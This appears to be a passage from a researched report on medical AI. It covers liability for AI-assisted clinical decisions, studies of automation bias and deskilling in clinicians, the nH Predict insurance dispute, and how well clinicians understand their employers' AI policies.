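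Product liability is also harder to apply to decision support because a clinician decides whether to act on the software's output. The developer can argue that the clinician's decision caused the injury, and the argument is stronger if the license says that the clinician makes the final decision. Product liability would be easier to apply to the automatic repeat lactate order, because no clinician decided to place it.

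### Following or rejecting the AI's advice

Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019), in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, set out eight scenarios for a physician who receives a recommendation from AI. The advice either matches standard care or departs from it, it is either right or wrong for the patient, and the physician either follows or rejects it. Suppose standard care for a patient is two liters of fluid. The software may recommend that amount or only half a liter, and either amount could be the right one for this particular patient. The likely results are as follows:

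| The AI recommends | The advice is | If the physician follows it | If the physician rejects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard care | Right | No injury, no liability | Injury, liability |
| Standard care | Wrong | Injury, no liability | No injury, no liability |
| Non-standard care | Right | No injury, no liability | Injury, no liability |
| Non-standard care | Wrong | Injury, liability | No injury, no liability |

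The patient is injured in four of the eight scenarios, but the physician is liable in only two. In both, she departed from standard care, once by rejecting good advice and once by following bad advice. Her liability would be the same if she had never seen the AI's recommendation, because the legal standard is what other physicians would do, not what the software recommends.

The third row is the most troubling. The AI correctly recommends half a liter, the physician gives the usual two liters, and the patient is harmed but has no claim. AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* reports that Price and colleagues concluded that the legally safest use of AI is "as a confirmatory tool to support existing decision-making processes". A physician who uses it only in that way loses its benefit in cases where it might have improved on normal practice.

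The scenarios are simpler than most real decisions because each has one standard treatment, and everyone can later agree on whether the advice was right. In practice, physicians often disagree about how much fluid to give in sepsis, and most courts don't accept a guideline as conclusive proof of the standard of care. The scenarios also start with a recommendation, so they don't cover cases where the AI fails to flag a problem.

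Price and colleagues expected the law to change slowly. According to HealthExec, they thought courts would accept reliance on AI as a defense for departing from standard care well before they held physicians liable for rejecting AI advice. MedTech Dive reports that they also thought AI might eventually become part of the standard of care. A physician could then be negligent simply for ignoring it.

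Neither change has clearly happened, and there appears to be no published US decision that found a physician negligent simply for not using AI. But the standard may be shifting. In May 2024 the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars whose summaries of the law influence courts, approved a new restatement of malpractice law. It gives customary practice less weight and lets a jury find that a common practice was not reasonable care. State courts don't have to adopt it, but where they do, the physician's position in the third row of the table becomes less secure. A patient could argue that a competent physician would have taken well-tested AI advice seriously even though most colleagues still gave two liters.

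### What the court cases show

Mello and Guha reviewed 803 court cases and studied 51 decisions about physical injuries from AI or other software, some of them outside health care. The medical cases fell into three groups.

In the first group, the software managed care or resources. The plaintiffs in *Lowe v. Cerner* argued that a confusing screen had led physicians to believe they had scheduled something when they hadn't, and the court let the claim stand. In *Ambrose v. St. Joseph's Hospital of Atlanta*, patients accused a hospital of failing to update the software on a surgical microscope. They could sue for ordinary negligence instead of malpractice because the software had an administrative function. This distinction can matter a great deal because many states put special limits on malpractice claims.

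In the second group of cases, a clinician consulted software before making a decision. In *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems*, an Alabama case, a heart-screening program classed a young adult with a family history of congenital heart defects as "normal". The physicians followed the result, and he died weeks later. The claim against the physicians could go to trial on the argument that they should have questioned the result or reached the right answer themselves. The court dismissed the ordinary negligence claim against the developer, partly because the license protected it and partly because the company was not a "healthcare provider" under state law. Other courts have allowed negligence claims against developers, so the outcome may depend on the state and the contract.

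The third group concerned software inside devices. *Seargeant v. Orthopedic Associates Medical Clinic* followed a lethal dose of morphine from an infusion pump that someone had reprogrammed incorrectly. Claims against the makers of such devices often failed because patients pointed to the malfunction but couldn't name a specific design flaw. Courts are not consistent here either. Maliha and colleagues describe one court that dismissed a claim against a surgical robot's manufacturer because the patient couldn't show how the robot's error messages and failure had caused his injuries. Another court, with relatively little discussion, approved a jury's award against a developer whose software had made a catheter keep burning heart tissue.

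Across these cases, Mello and Guha found that courts didn't seem to distinguish AI from traditional software. A decision about a badly designed software menu could therefore influence a later case about a model that nobody can fully explain. Mello and Guha also expect patients to have trouble proving that a physician should have distrusted a particular output, because a model can work well for most patients but badly for a few groups.

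Fifty-one decisions are a small and unusual sample, because many claims settle confidentially and judges publish opinions mainly when the parties dispute a point of law. The decisions show which arguments courts have accepted, but not how often AI injures patients or how often those patients receive compensation.

*Sampson* has already affected lawyers' advice. HLC's *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* suggests that developers could reduce their risk by making clear in marketing and training that a tool supports rather than replaces medical judgment. Developers therefore have a legal reason to call a product an aid even if they expect busy clinicians to rely on it. Mello and Guha advise hospitals to negotiate contracts that make developers pay for errors in the model's output and hospitals pay for poor deployment or misuse. They think hospitals can get such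 terms because many developers are competing for their business. This is most plausible for large health systems.

### US rules that already bind users

Malpractice law mostly applies after an injury, but some federal and state rules apply earlier and place duties on the people and organizations that use AI.

The main federal statutory duty comes from Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which prohibits discrimination in health programs that receive federal money. A 2024 rule of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) applies that prohibition to "patient care decision support tools". McDermott Will & Emery's *Section 1557 Patient Care Decision Support Tools* notes that the term also covers non-automated tools, so a paper scoring chart can count.

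Under the rule as it stands in the eCFR, the government's online copy of federal regulations, a hospital must not discriminate through its use of such a tool. It also has a continuing duty to make reasonable efforts to find out which of its tools use race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input. For each one it finds, it must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination. Hospitals had to comply by May 1, 2025.

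The hypothetical hospital's sepsis score almost certainly uses age, so the hospital would have to identify the score and consider whether it treats older patients unfairly. A model can work worse for one racial group even if it doesn't use race as an input. If a model used none of the listed characteristics, the duties to identify and reduce risk wouldn't cover it, but the general ban would.

In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down the parts of the 2024 rule that defined sex discrimination to include gender identity. HHS's *Notice of Vacatur Regarding Certain Provisions* (2026) confirmed in June that the other provisions remain in force. Hylant's *Key Section 1557 Nondiscrimination Provisions Permanently Vacated Following Court Rulings* (2026) reports that a Texas judge had earlier postponed the whole rule in Texas and Montana. The HHS notice doesn't mention that order,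 so it is a poor guide for hospitals in those two states.

The requirements of the Section 1557 rule are clearer than how HHS will enforce them. In July 2026 HHS ended liability for disparate impact (unintended unequal effects) under a different law, Title VI of the Civil Rights Act. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* says the change is limited to Title VI. But the Section 1557 rule borrows its specific prohibitions on race discrimination from the Title VI regulations, so the change may affect it indirectly. This matters for AI because the unequal effects of biased models are usually unintended. A hospital must still make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination, but it is unclear what HHS would do if it didn't. The American College of Radiology had already called HHS's enforcement intentions unclear in 2025, after the department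 reorganized and took down several compliance resources.

Texas regulates the clinician more directly. *S.B. No. 1188*, in effect since September 1, 2025, lets practitioners use AI for diagnosis or treatment recommendations if they act within the scope of their license and no other law forbids that use. They must review all records created with AI in line with the Texas Medical Board's standards and tell patients they use it. The attorney general can seek up to $5,000 for a negligent violation and $25,000 for a knowing one. After three violations, a regulator may suspend or revoke a license.

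The bill first introduced in the Texas Legislature was stricter and would have required practitioners to check that all information from the AI was accurate for the patient before entering it in the record. The final wording is more realistic, because a physician can review a risk score but often cannot confirm it. It also leaves much to the medical board. If the invented hospital were in Texas, the physician's review of the draft order set would easily fit the law. The automatic lactate order would be a harder case, because it creates a record before any practitioner has seen it, and the law doesn't specify whether reviewing it afterwards is enough.

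Since January 1, 2026, a second Texas law, House Bill 149, has required health care providers to tell patients clearly when they use AI in diagnosis or treatment. Providers must disclose this when they first provide the care, with limited exceptions for emergencies, according to Arnall Golden Gregory's *Texas Requires Providers to Make Disclosures to Patients*. TMLT's *Texas physicians must disclose use of AI under new state rules* describes both laws as in effect.

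Other states attach legal consequences to human review. Since 2025, California has required a disclaimer on messages that generative AI writes about a patient's health, unless a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message first. Illinois prohibited AI from making independent therapeutic decisions in mental health care in August 2025, and a licensed professional must approve any treatment plan that AI helps write.

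None of these laws directly settles who compensates an injured patient, because the penalties go to the state. A patient's lawyer could still use a violation as evidence of negligence.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets duties that apply before any injury occurs, while a separate law covers compensation afterwards. The Act treats AI as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs an independent assessment, which includes most software for diagnosis and treatment. It also treats AI used for emergency patient triage as high-risk.

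A hospital that deploys a high-risk system must follow the developer's instructions and assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must also give them the support they need, so naming an overworked physician as the overseer would not be enough. The hospital must monitor the system, suspend use if the system appears dangerous, and keep any automatic logs it controls for at least six months.

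The EU has given hospitals more time to prepare for the AI Act's duties on high-risk systems. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law took effect on July 27, 2026, and delayed these duties until December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as emergency triage, and until August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The rules for medical devices could change again, because the European Commission proposed in December 2025 to move devices to a part of the Act where most of these duties would not apply directly.

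Product Liability Directive 2024/2853 deals with compensation. It covers products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026, and it expressly includes software and AI. A 1985 directive still covers earlier products. The patient must prove a defect, an injury and a causal link, but doesn't have to prove that the developer was careless.

The directive removes several of the obstacles that patients face in the United States:

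- If a patient presents a plausible claim, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link once the patient shows that it is likely.
- A developer remains liable for defects in updates that it controls. After the faulty update to the repeat lactate order, it could not defend itself by showing that the software was sound when the hospital bought it.
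- A contract can't exclude or limit the developer's liability to the injured person, so a license like the one in *Sampson* would give much less protection.

The meaning of "defective" is still a problem for the patient. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and it is unclear what they are entitled to expect from a model known to miss one sepsis case in five. The directive makes it easier to find out how the model works, but a court could examine all of the developer's data and still conclude that the model was as safe as people were entitled to expect.

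National law still governs most claims against clinicians and hospitals. The European Commission had proposed a separate directive to make fault easier to prove in AI cases, but announced in 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. A hospital that substantially modifies an AI system after buying it may count as the manufacturer under the product directive. Retraining a sepsis model on local records might qualify as such a modification. Under the two EU laws, a patient generally has three years to bring a product claim after learning of the injury and who is responsible, but a hospital may delete its AI logs after six months unless another law requires it to keep them, so the logs could be gone before the patient sues.

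Few countries in the World Health Organization's European region, which extends beyond the EU to Central Asia, have liability rules written specifically for medical AI. *Artificial Intelligence Is Reshaping Health Systems*, published by the WHO's European office in November 2025, reports survey answers from 50 of the region's 53 member states. Fewer than one in ten had liability standards for AI in health care, while 64% already used AI-assisted diagnostics and 86% named legal uncertainty as a barrier to adoption. Governments reported on themselves in the survey. Countries without AI-specific standards still have ordinary negligence and product law.

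### Whom mock jurors blame

Because there are so few verdicts, researchers have asked members of the public to judge hypothetical cases. HealthITAnalytics' *Providers Seen as Less Liable for Following AI Recommendations* describes an online experiment with a representative sample of 2,000 US adults. Each read one of four scenarios in which a physician accepted or rejected a drug dose recommended by AI and the patient was harmed. The recommended dose was either standard or non-standard.

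Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) found that a physician who received standard advice from an AI was better off accepting it. When the AI recommended a non-standard dose, however, rejecting the advice and giving standard care did not give the physician the same protection. Price and colleagues' analysis suggests that standard care should have been the safe choice in both cases. The study's participants apparently treated the AI's advice as relevant to whether the physician had acted reasonably.

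Radiology offers a sharper test because the missed finding is still visible on the scan. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein and colleagues asked 1,334 adults to judge a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. Some participants read that the radiologist had used no AI. Others read that AI had missed the problem too, or that it had found the problem and the radiologist had disagreed. The table shows the share who sided with the patient:

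| | No AI | AI also missed it | AI found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain bleed | 56% | 50% | 73% |
| Lung cancer | 65% | 64% | 79% |

Buying AI therefore creates a risk for the radiologist when the AI is right and she is wrong, but gives her little protection when both are wrong. The differences in blame between using no AI and using an AI that also missed the finding were too small to be reliable. Participants who were also told how often the AI made mistakes were less inclined to blame the radiologist, most clearly in the brain bleed case. A real jury could consider the error rate only if someone presented it.

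Whether the radiologist reads the scan before seeing the AI's result also affects how people judge her. In a later experiment by Bernstein's group, the AI had flagged a brain bleed that the radiologist missed. About three-quarters of participants thought she had failed in her duty of care if she looked at the scan only once, with the AI's result already available. Just over half thought so if she had first read the scan alone and then again with the AI's result. The patient's injury was the same in both cases, but participants evidently saw two readings as more careful. Two readings also take longer, so a hospital that wanted this protection for its radiologists would have to pay for the extra time.

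People may blame the hospital less than its control over the system would justify. In *Public vs Physician Views of Liability for Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021), Khullar and colleagues asked the public and physicians who should be liable for an error made with AI. About 66% of the public held the physician liable and 23% the health care organization, compared with 57% and 29% of physicians. The pattern resembles Elish's moral crumple zone, although respondents may have found it easier to imagine a physician than a committee that sets thresholds.

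These studies measure first reactions to a short text. Real jurors hear experts from both sides, receive instructions from a judge and have to persuade one another, and any of these could strengthen or remove an effect. Most disputes never reach a jury. *Outcomes of Medical Malpractice Litigation Against US Physicians* (Jena et al., 2012) found that about one in 20 litigated claims ended in a trial verdict, and that physicians won roughly 80% of those. In Bernstein's experiment, more than half of the participants sided with the patient even when the radiologist had used no AI. The experiment's percentages therefore do not reliably predict how often radiologists would lose in court. The differences between the versions are more informative, because the participants read nearly identical cases, and lawyers deciding whether to settle may expect a jury to react similarly.

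## Whether the responsible clinician can catch the AI's errors

A court or medical board that blames a physician for signing a bad recommendation assumes she could have recognized it as bad. Laws that require human review rest on the same assumption. In the invented hospital, a physician opens a draft order for two liters of fluid. To judge it, she needs information the software didn't supply, such as the swelling in the patient's legs or a typed note about heart failure. She also needs time to look, the skill to know how much fluid a failing heart can take, and the freedom to reject the draft without trouble from a manager. If any of these is missing, her signature may show only that she saw the order.

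### Experiments with wrong advice

Researchers study automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contradicting evidence, by giving clinicians wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial conducted in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI. According to the trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, the course covered how to evaluate a language model's output.

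Each physician worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT or ignore it. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into ChatGPT's suggestions on three of the cases. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT. In the newsletter *AI-Rx*, Patel reports average diagnostic scores of 84.9% with error-free suggestions and 73.3% with the errors.

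That is a difference of 11.6 points across all six cases. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the wrong suggestions lowered physicians' scores by about 23 points on the other three. The trial compared wrong advice with right advice, so it doesn't show how well the physicians would have done without ChatGPT. It also doesn't show whether the course helped, because everyone took it. But the course and the freedom to ignore the AI clearly weren't enough to protect physicians from the wrong suggestions.

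In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians multiple-choice questions about skin disease. Each physician answered alone, then saw an AI assistant's answer with the sources it cited, and could change their own answer. In 48 of the 736 decisions, the physician's first answer was right and the AI's was wrong. The physicians kept their right answer in 31 of these and gave it up in 17.

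The citations may account for much of the difference. Physicians gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 decisions when they thought at least one source supported the AI's wrong answer, but in only 2 of 25 when they thought none did. The researchers didn't assign convincing citations at random, so the questions that had them may have been harder. Still, the result is worrying because the physicians who gave way had looked at the AI's evidence, which is what hospitals usually ask reviewers to do.

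Two experiments from 2023 had already found large effects with other kinds of AI. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms for signs of cancer, with a suggested rating that supposedly came from AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that when the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. Even long experience therefore gave only partial protection. A real product should be wrong much less often than 12 times in 40, so these figures don't show how many errors would get through in a clinic.

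The other experiment tested whether explanations help. Jabbour and colleagues, in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, asked 457 hospital clinicians to find the cause of patients' breathing failure from written cases and chest X-rays. The clinicians were right 73% of the time without AI. A deliberately biased AI, which for example overdiagnosed pneumonia in patients aged 80 or older, lowered their accuracy by 11.3 points. Some clinicians also saw an explanation, in the form of shading on the X-ray that showed which areas had influenced the AI. The shading could have revealed that the AI was relying on irrelevant parts of the image, but accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the improvement over the biased AI without shading was too small to be reliable.

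Later research hasn't made explanations look much safer. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* concludes that they don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), however, cites evidence that they help when checking the AI's output is easier than doing the task alone. A draft fluid order could include the note "no heart failure in coded diagnoses; typed notes not searched", and the physician would know to check the typed notes. A ranked list of the measurements behind a risk score would give her little she could check in a few minutes.

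There is less evidence on training. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites work suggesting that physicians gain more from language models if they have had training in AI. That gain could come from making better use of good advice rather than from noticing bad advice.

### Losing the skill to check

Clinicians who rely on AI may also lose some of the skill they need to check it. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) summarizes a study by Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. The study covered 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced endoscopists at four centers in Poland performed without AI, some before the centers introduced it and some after. The endoscopists found at least one adenoma (a precancerous growth) in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones. HMP Global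 Learning Network's *AI Exposure May Reduce Polyp Detection Skills* gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the drop, so the true effect could be slight or very serious.

The study was observational and involved only one AI system, as The Decoder points out. Patients who had an examination without AI after its introduction may have differed from earlier patients. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, and the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower after exposure to AI. But the endoscopists may also have been busier in the later period. The study also doesn't show that patients were worse off overall, since examinations with AI may have found more adenomas.

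Even a small loss of skill matters when the AI is unavailable or misses something without warning. Under the invented hospital's register, nurses will score vital signs by hand if the sepsis system is down, but nurses who haven't done this for a year may be slow and inaccurate. Experts cited by The Decoder recommend regular practice without AI. This seems sensible and inexpensive, although the Polish study didn't test whether such practice restores the endoscopists' detection rate.

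### The arithmetic of review

Even a skilled physician with good information needs time to review the AI's recommendations. If she receives 40 a shift and needs 4 minutes to review each, she will spend 160 minutes on review, more than a fifth of a 12-hour shift. Suppose a hospital's AI tools make 1,000 recommendations and 5% of them, or 50, are wrong. If clinicians catch 60% of the errors, 20 will still reach patients.

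These numbers are invented, but a hospital can substitute its own. The table shows how the result changes with different assumptions.

| Change | Wrong recommendations | Share caught | Errors that reach patients | Total review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 60% | 20 | 67 hours |
| 2 minutes per review, not 4 | 50 | 40% | 30 | 33 hours |
| Better detection in the same time | 50 | 80% | 10 | 67 hours |
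| Half as many alerts | 25 | 60% | 10 | 33 hours |
| AI wrong 2% of the time, not 5% | 20 | 60% | 8 | 67 hours |
| A second, independent reviewer | 50 | 84% | 8 | 133 hours |

In the table, halving the alerts cuts the time the physician needs to 80 minutes a shift and halves the number of errors that reach patients. But the table omits the extra sepsis cases that the system would miss if the hospital halved the alerts by raising the threshold. The hospital gains much more by removing duplicates and alerts that never change anyone's treatment.

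A more accurate AI helps as much as a second reviewer and takes no extra staff time. The remaining errors might be harder to notice, because a physician would see fewer than one a shift. But even if she caught only 40% of the 20 remaining errors, the number reaching patients would be 12, down from 20.

The table is based on the assumption that rushed physicians catch fewer errors, but the effect of time pressure may depend on the task. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes an experiment in which pathology experts estimated the share of tumor cells in tissue samples. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, wrong AI advice led an expert to abandon a correct judgment about whether the share was above 25%. Time pressure didn't change how often this happened, but it seemed to make the experts' estimates in those cases less accurate. The researchers had too little suitable data for formal statistical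 tests, so this is only suggestive.

If a hospital knows that about 20 errors in every 1,000 recommendations will get past careful reviewers, it has accepted that rate by choosing the process. Disciplining a physician for each of those errors would make her a moral crumple zone in Elish's sense. The hospital should ask whether she reviewed the recommendation as carefully as the process allowed.

### A signature without an independent decision: nH Predict

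Outsiders can't easily tell whether a clinician was free to disagree with the AI, because a signature given under pressure looks the same as one given after careful thought. A US insurance dispute shows how a company could require a human signature and still leave little room for an independent decision.

The dispute concerns nH Predict, an algorithm from naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth Group. It compares a patient with similar people in a database of about 6 million and estimates how long they will need care after leaving the hospital, for example in a nursing home. If the insurer stops paying on the predicted day, a patient who isn't ready to go home must leave or pay for the care.

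Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news outlet STAT investigated the algorithm in 2023, in articles reprinted on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page. They obtained internal documents showing that naviHealth's case managers had to keep patients' stays within 3% of the algorithm's projected days in 2022, and within 1% in 2023. Under the 1% target, ten patients projected to stay a total of 100 days could stay 101. Former employees said that missing the target could lead to discipline or dismissal. One of them, Amber Lynch, said she lost her job for late paperwork and for missing performance goals that included this target.

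The targets in these documents applied to case managers, who collected the records, ran the algorithm and recommended whether to extend the stay. A physician made the final decision to stop paying. The physician might have been free to disagree with the algorithm but still have relied on a file from someone with a strong reason to agree with it. STAT also reported that a supervisor had told staff that one physician reviewer wasn't necessarily reading everything they wrote.

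UnitedHealth told STAT that naviHealth did not use the tool to deny care or give staff incentives to do so. It said medical directors made these decisions under Medicare's coverage criteria. A spokesperson said that the 1% target was one of several performance measures and that naviHealth didn't apply it to individual patients.

Patients and their families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. In its *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota dismissed most of their claims but let two contract claims continue. UnitedHealth's insurance documents said its clinical staff and physicians make decisions about care, and the plaintiffs allege that it used nH Predict in place of physicians. They also allege that patients win more than 90% of appeals against denied claims. The judge had to treat these allegations as true at that stage, so the ruling doesn't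 establish that they are.

In March 2026, the court's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) required UnitedHealth to produce documents on how nH Predict works and whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions. The company also had to produce records on the evaluation and pay of staff who made recommendations about care. The order did not decide whether nH Predict determined coverage. The court's *Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until October 14 to disclose their experts. HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, reported that the court hadn't yet decided whether the case could proceed as a class action.

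HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* provides firmer numbers on a related matter. It examined decisions by 19 insurers in June 2024 on whether to pay for admission to a skilled nursing facility. The insurers reversed 97% of the naviHealth denials that patients appealed.

Across all 19 insurers, patients appealed 18% of denials and won 95% of those appeals, so insurers reversed about 17% of all denials. Nobody knows how many of the others were mistakes, so the 97% can't be applied to all denials. The investigation covered admission rather than length of stay, and its findings don't mention nH Predict. The high rate of successful appeals across all insurers suggests that the first review is often poor, with or without this algorithm.

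A hospital could unintentionally create similar pressure, for example by ranking physicians on how often they accept the sepsis system's draft orders. It would be much better for a colleague to read a sample of accepted and rejected drafts and judge whether each decision was reasonable.

### Rejecting good advice

Physicians can also harm patients by rejecting correct advice. In Chanda and colleagues' study, rejecting good advice led to more wrong answers than accepting bad advice did. In 171 decisions, the physician was wrong at first and the AI was right, and physicians kept their wrong answer in 61 of them. In 17 other decisions, they gave up a right answer when the AI was wrong. The AI was usually right, so physicians had many more chances to reject good advice than to accept bad advice. With the AI's help, their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

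A hospital that counts only the errors its clinicians catch will overestimate the benefit of review, because clinicians also reject some good advice. In the example, 950 of the 1,000 recommendations are right. If clinicians catch 30 errors but wrongly reject 4% of the good recommendations, they introduce 38 new errors. Review may still be worthwhile, because stopping one dangerous antibiotic can matter more than wrongly refusing several blood tests.

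Trials generally find that language models help clinicians, though sometimes only slightly. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports clearer benefits in a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, whether the AI gave the first or second opinion. But clinicians working with the AI weren't clearly better than the AI alone.

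Such results don't justify removing the physician, because in a written case somebody has already examined the patient and decided which facts to include. On a ward, the AI may not have the fact that matters, such as the swollen legs.

Breast screening offers better evidence from real patients. In *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial*, Hernström and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to standard screening or screening with AI. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, AI sent most mammograms to one radiologist and the riskiest to two, and it marked suspicious areas. Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and false alarms were only slightly more common. Radiologists also did 44% fewer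 readings. Automation bias may still have caused some misses, but it didn't outweigh the benefit.

In another trial in routine care, researchers looked for signs that physicians were copying the AI. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports that they couldn't reliably tell the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from those of physicians who didn't. This is reassuring about copying, but it doesn't show how the physicians would have responded to a serious error.

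### Remedies and their evidence

Making an independent judgment before seeing the AI's output has the most direct experimental support. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and other ways of making people think before accepting an AI's suggestions in a nonclinical task, choosing food ingredients. These methods reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations did, but participants liked the most effective designs least.

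Deciding first can also make clinicians too resistant to the AI's advice. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists and found that those who recorded a provisional reading before seeing the AI's result agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. Deciding first doesn't remove automation bias either, since the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study all answered alone first and still showed it. The method suits scans and draft orders, where the physician can write down a finding or a dose before opening the AI's version, but it can't work for a sepsis alert, which is meant to draw attention to a patient no one was already worried about.

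A second reader helps most when they don't know what the AI or the first reader concluded. In the table, two reviewers who each catch 60% of errors together miss only 8 of 50, because the second catches 60% of the 20 that the first missed. If the same persuasive citation misleads both, the second might catch only a quarter of those 20, and 15 would get through. The Swedish trial suggests that a hospital can reserve second readers for the riskiest cases, although it didn't test how well second readers protect against the AI's own errors.

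The evidence for reducing alerts comes mostly from older software. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system*, Ancker and colleagues (2017) studied 112 primary care clinicians and found that the likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by 30% with each additional reminder during a visit. Visits with many reminders may involve sicker patients and harder decisions, so the number of reminders may not explain the whole drop. Cutting useless alerts is a good first step even if the effect on attention is smaller than it looks, because it also saves time.

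Protected review time has the weakest direct evidence. The pathology experiment found that time pressure did not change how often experts gave way to wrong advice, but it tested short deadlines rather than the workload of a busy ward. The main argument for protected time is that a physician with 80 free minutes can't do 160 minutes of review. If the hospital can't find the time or reduce the alerts, it should stop describing those orders as prepared for approval. When a physician always signs such orders unread, the AI is in practice placing them itself, so the hospital should require the same evidence and limits as it would for any AI that acts on its own.

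## Making sure clinicians know the limits at the point of care

Having enough time for review won't help a clinician who misunderstands what the software has done. In the invented hospital, the committee recorded in the register that the system orders repeat lactate tests by itself. A nurse on her first night there has probably never opened the register, so she relies on the patient, the screen and what the previous nurse told her.

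### What to know at the moment of use

A clinician looking at an alert, a draft or an order needs to know five things about it:

- Did software produce it? If she thinks a colleague wrote an order, she may also assume that the colleague examined the patient.
- Has the software acted, or is it waiting? If she mistakes a draft antibiotic order for a signed one, she will wait for a drug that nobody is preparing.
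- Is this a patient the software was built for? The sepsis score covers adults only, so if a 16-year-old is in an adult bed, the absence of an alert means nothing.
- Who has to respond, and by when?
- How can she override it for this patient, and whom does she call to stop it for everyone?

Accuracy figures and details of the training data can be a click away, because the people who choose and test the system need them more than a nurse does during a shift. Staff interviewed for *Perceptions of Health Care Professionals on the Integration and Use of AI*, a study in cancer care, similarly wanted clinicians to know which AI tools were available, how to use them and where they fell short, so that clinicians could detect errors.

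### What clinicians know now

Physicians seem to be becoming more aware of the AI at their own workplaces. In the AMA's survey of 1,692 physicians in early 2026, 9% were unsure which uses of AI their practice offered, down from 18% in 2024. The AMA gives no response rate.

Many nurses don't know whether their employer has a policy on AI in patient care. Carter (2026) surveyed 1,136 US nurses in June and early July 2026 for *Workplace Policy Awareness, Training, and Supervisory Support*. Of these, 47.0% said their workplace had a policy, 32.5% said it had none and 20.5% didn't know. The nurses came from a paid online panel, which may overrepresent people who are comfortable with technology, and Carter reports no response rate. Nobody compared the answers with the employers' actual policies, so some nurses who answered yes or no may have been wrong.

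Nurses who didn't know whether a policy existed were less likely to use generative AI than those who said there was none. They may have been waiting to be told the rules, or they may not have looked for a policy because they didn't use AI.

Staff can be unsure whether their workplace even uses AI. Uygun İlikhan, Ülke and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic and ambivalent attitudes toward clinical artificial intelligence*, surveyed 260 people at one hospital in Ankara, nearly all physicians or nurses. About a quarter said AI was in use where they worked, 40.0% said it wasn't, and 35.4% weren't sure. Some of the disagreement may reflect real differences between departments. This survey has no published response rate either.

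Companies that sell to hospitals have run their own surveys, but they have an interest in finding an unmet need. Fierce Healthcare's *57% of healthcare professionals have encountered or used unauthorized AI tools* describes a December 2025 survey of 518 professionals by Wolters Kluwer, which sells AI tools for health care. One in ten had used an unauthorized AI tool for direct patient care, and a hospital's register would not cover such a tool.

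In the same vendor survey, 29% of providers and 17% of administrators were aware of their organization's main AI policies, according to HMP Global Learning Network. This is odd because administrators were about three times as likely as providers to help develop those policies (Wolters Kluwer, 2026). One possible reason is that providers who know the rules for note-writing tools believe they know the whole policy.

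Physicians' AI training is uneven. In the AMA's survey, 27% of physicians had received no AI training from any source, and only 11% of those with some training said they had received a lot. *Oncologists' knowledge, attitudes and needs about artificial intelligence in clinical oncology* reports a small survey with a known response rate of 59.5% (25 of 42 eligible cancer physicians in Luxembourg). All 25 had used a language model, but 22 had no formal AI training.

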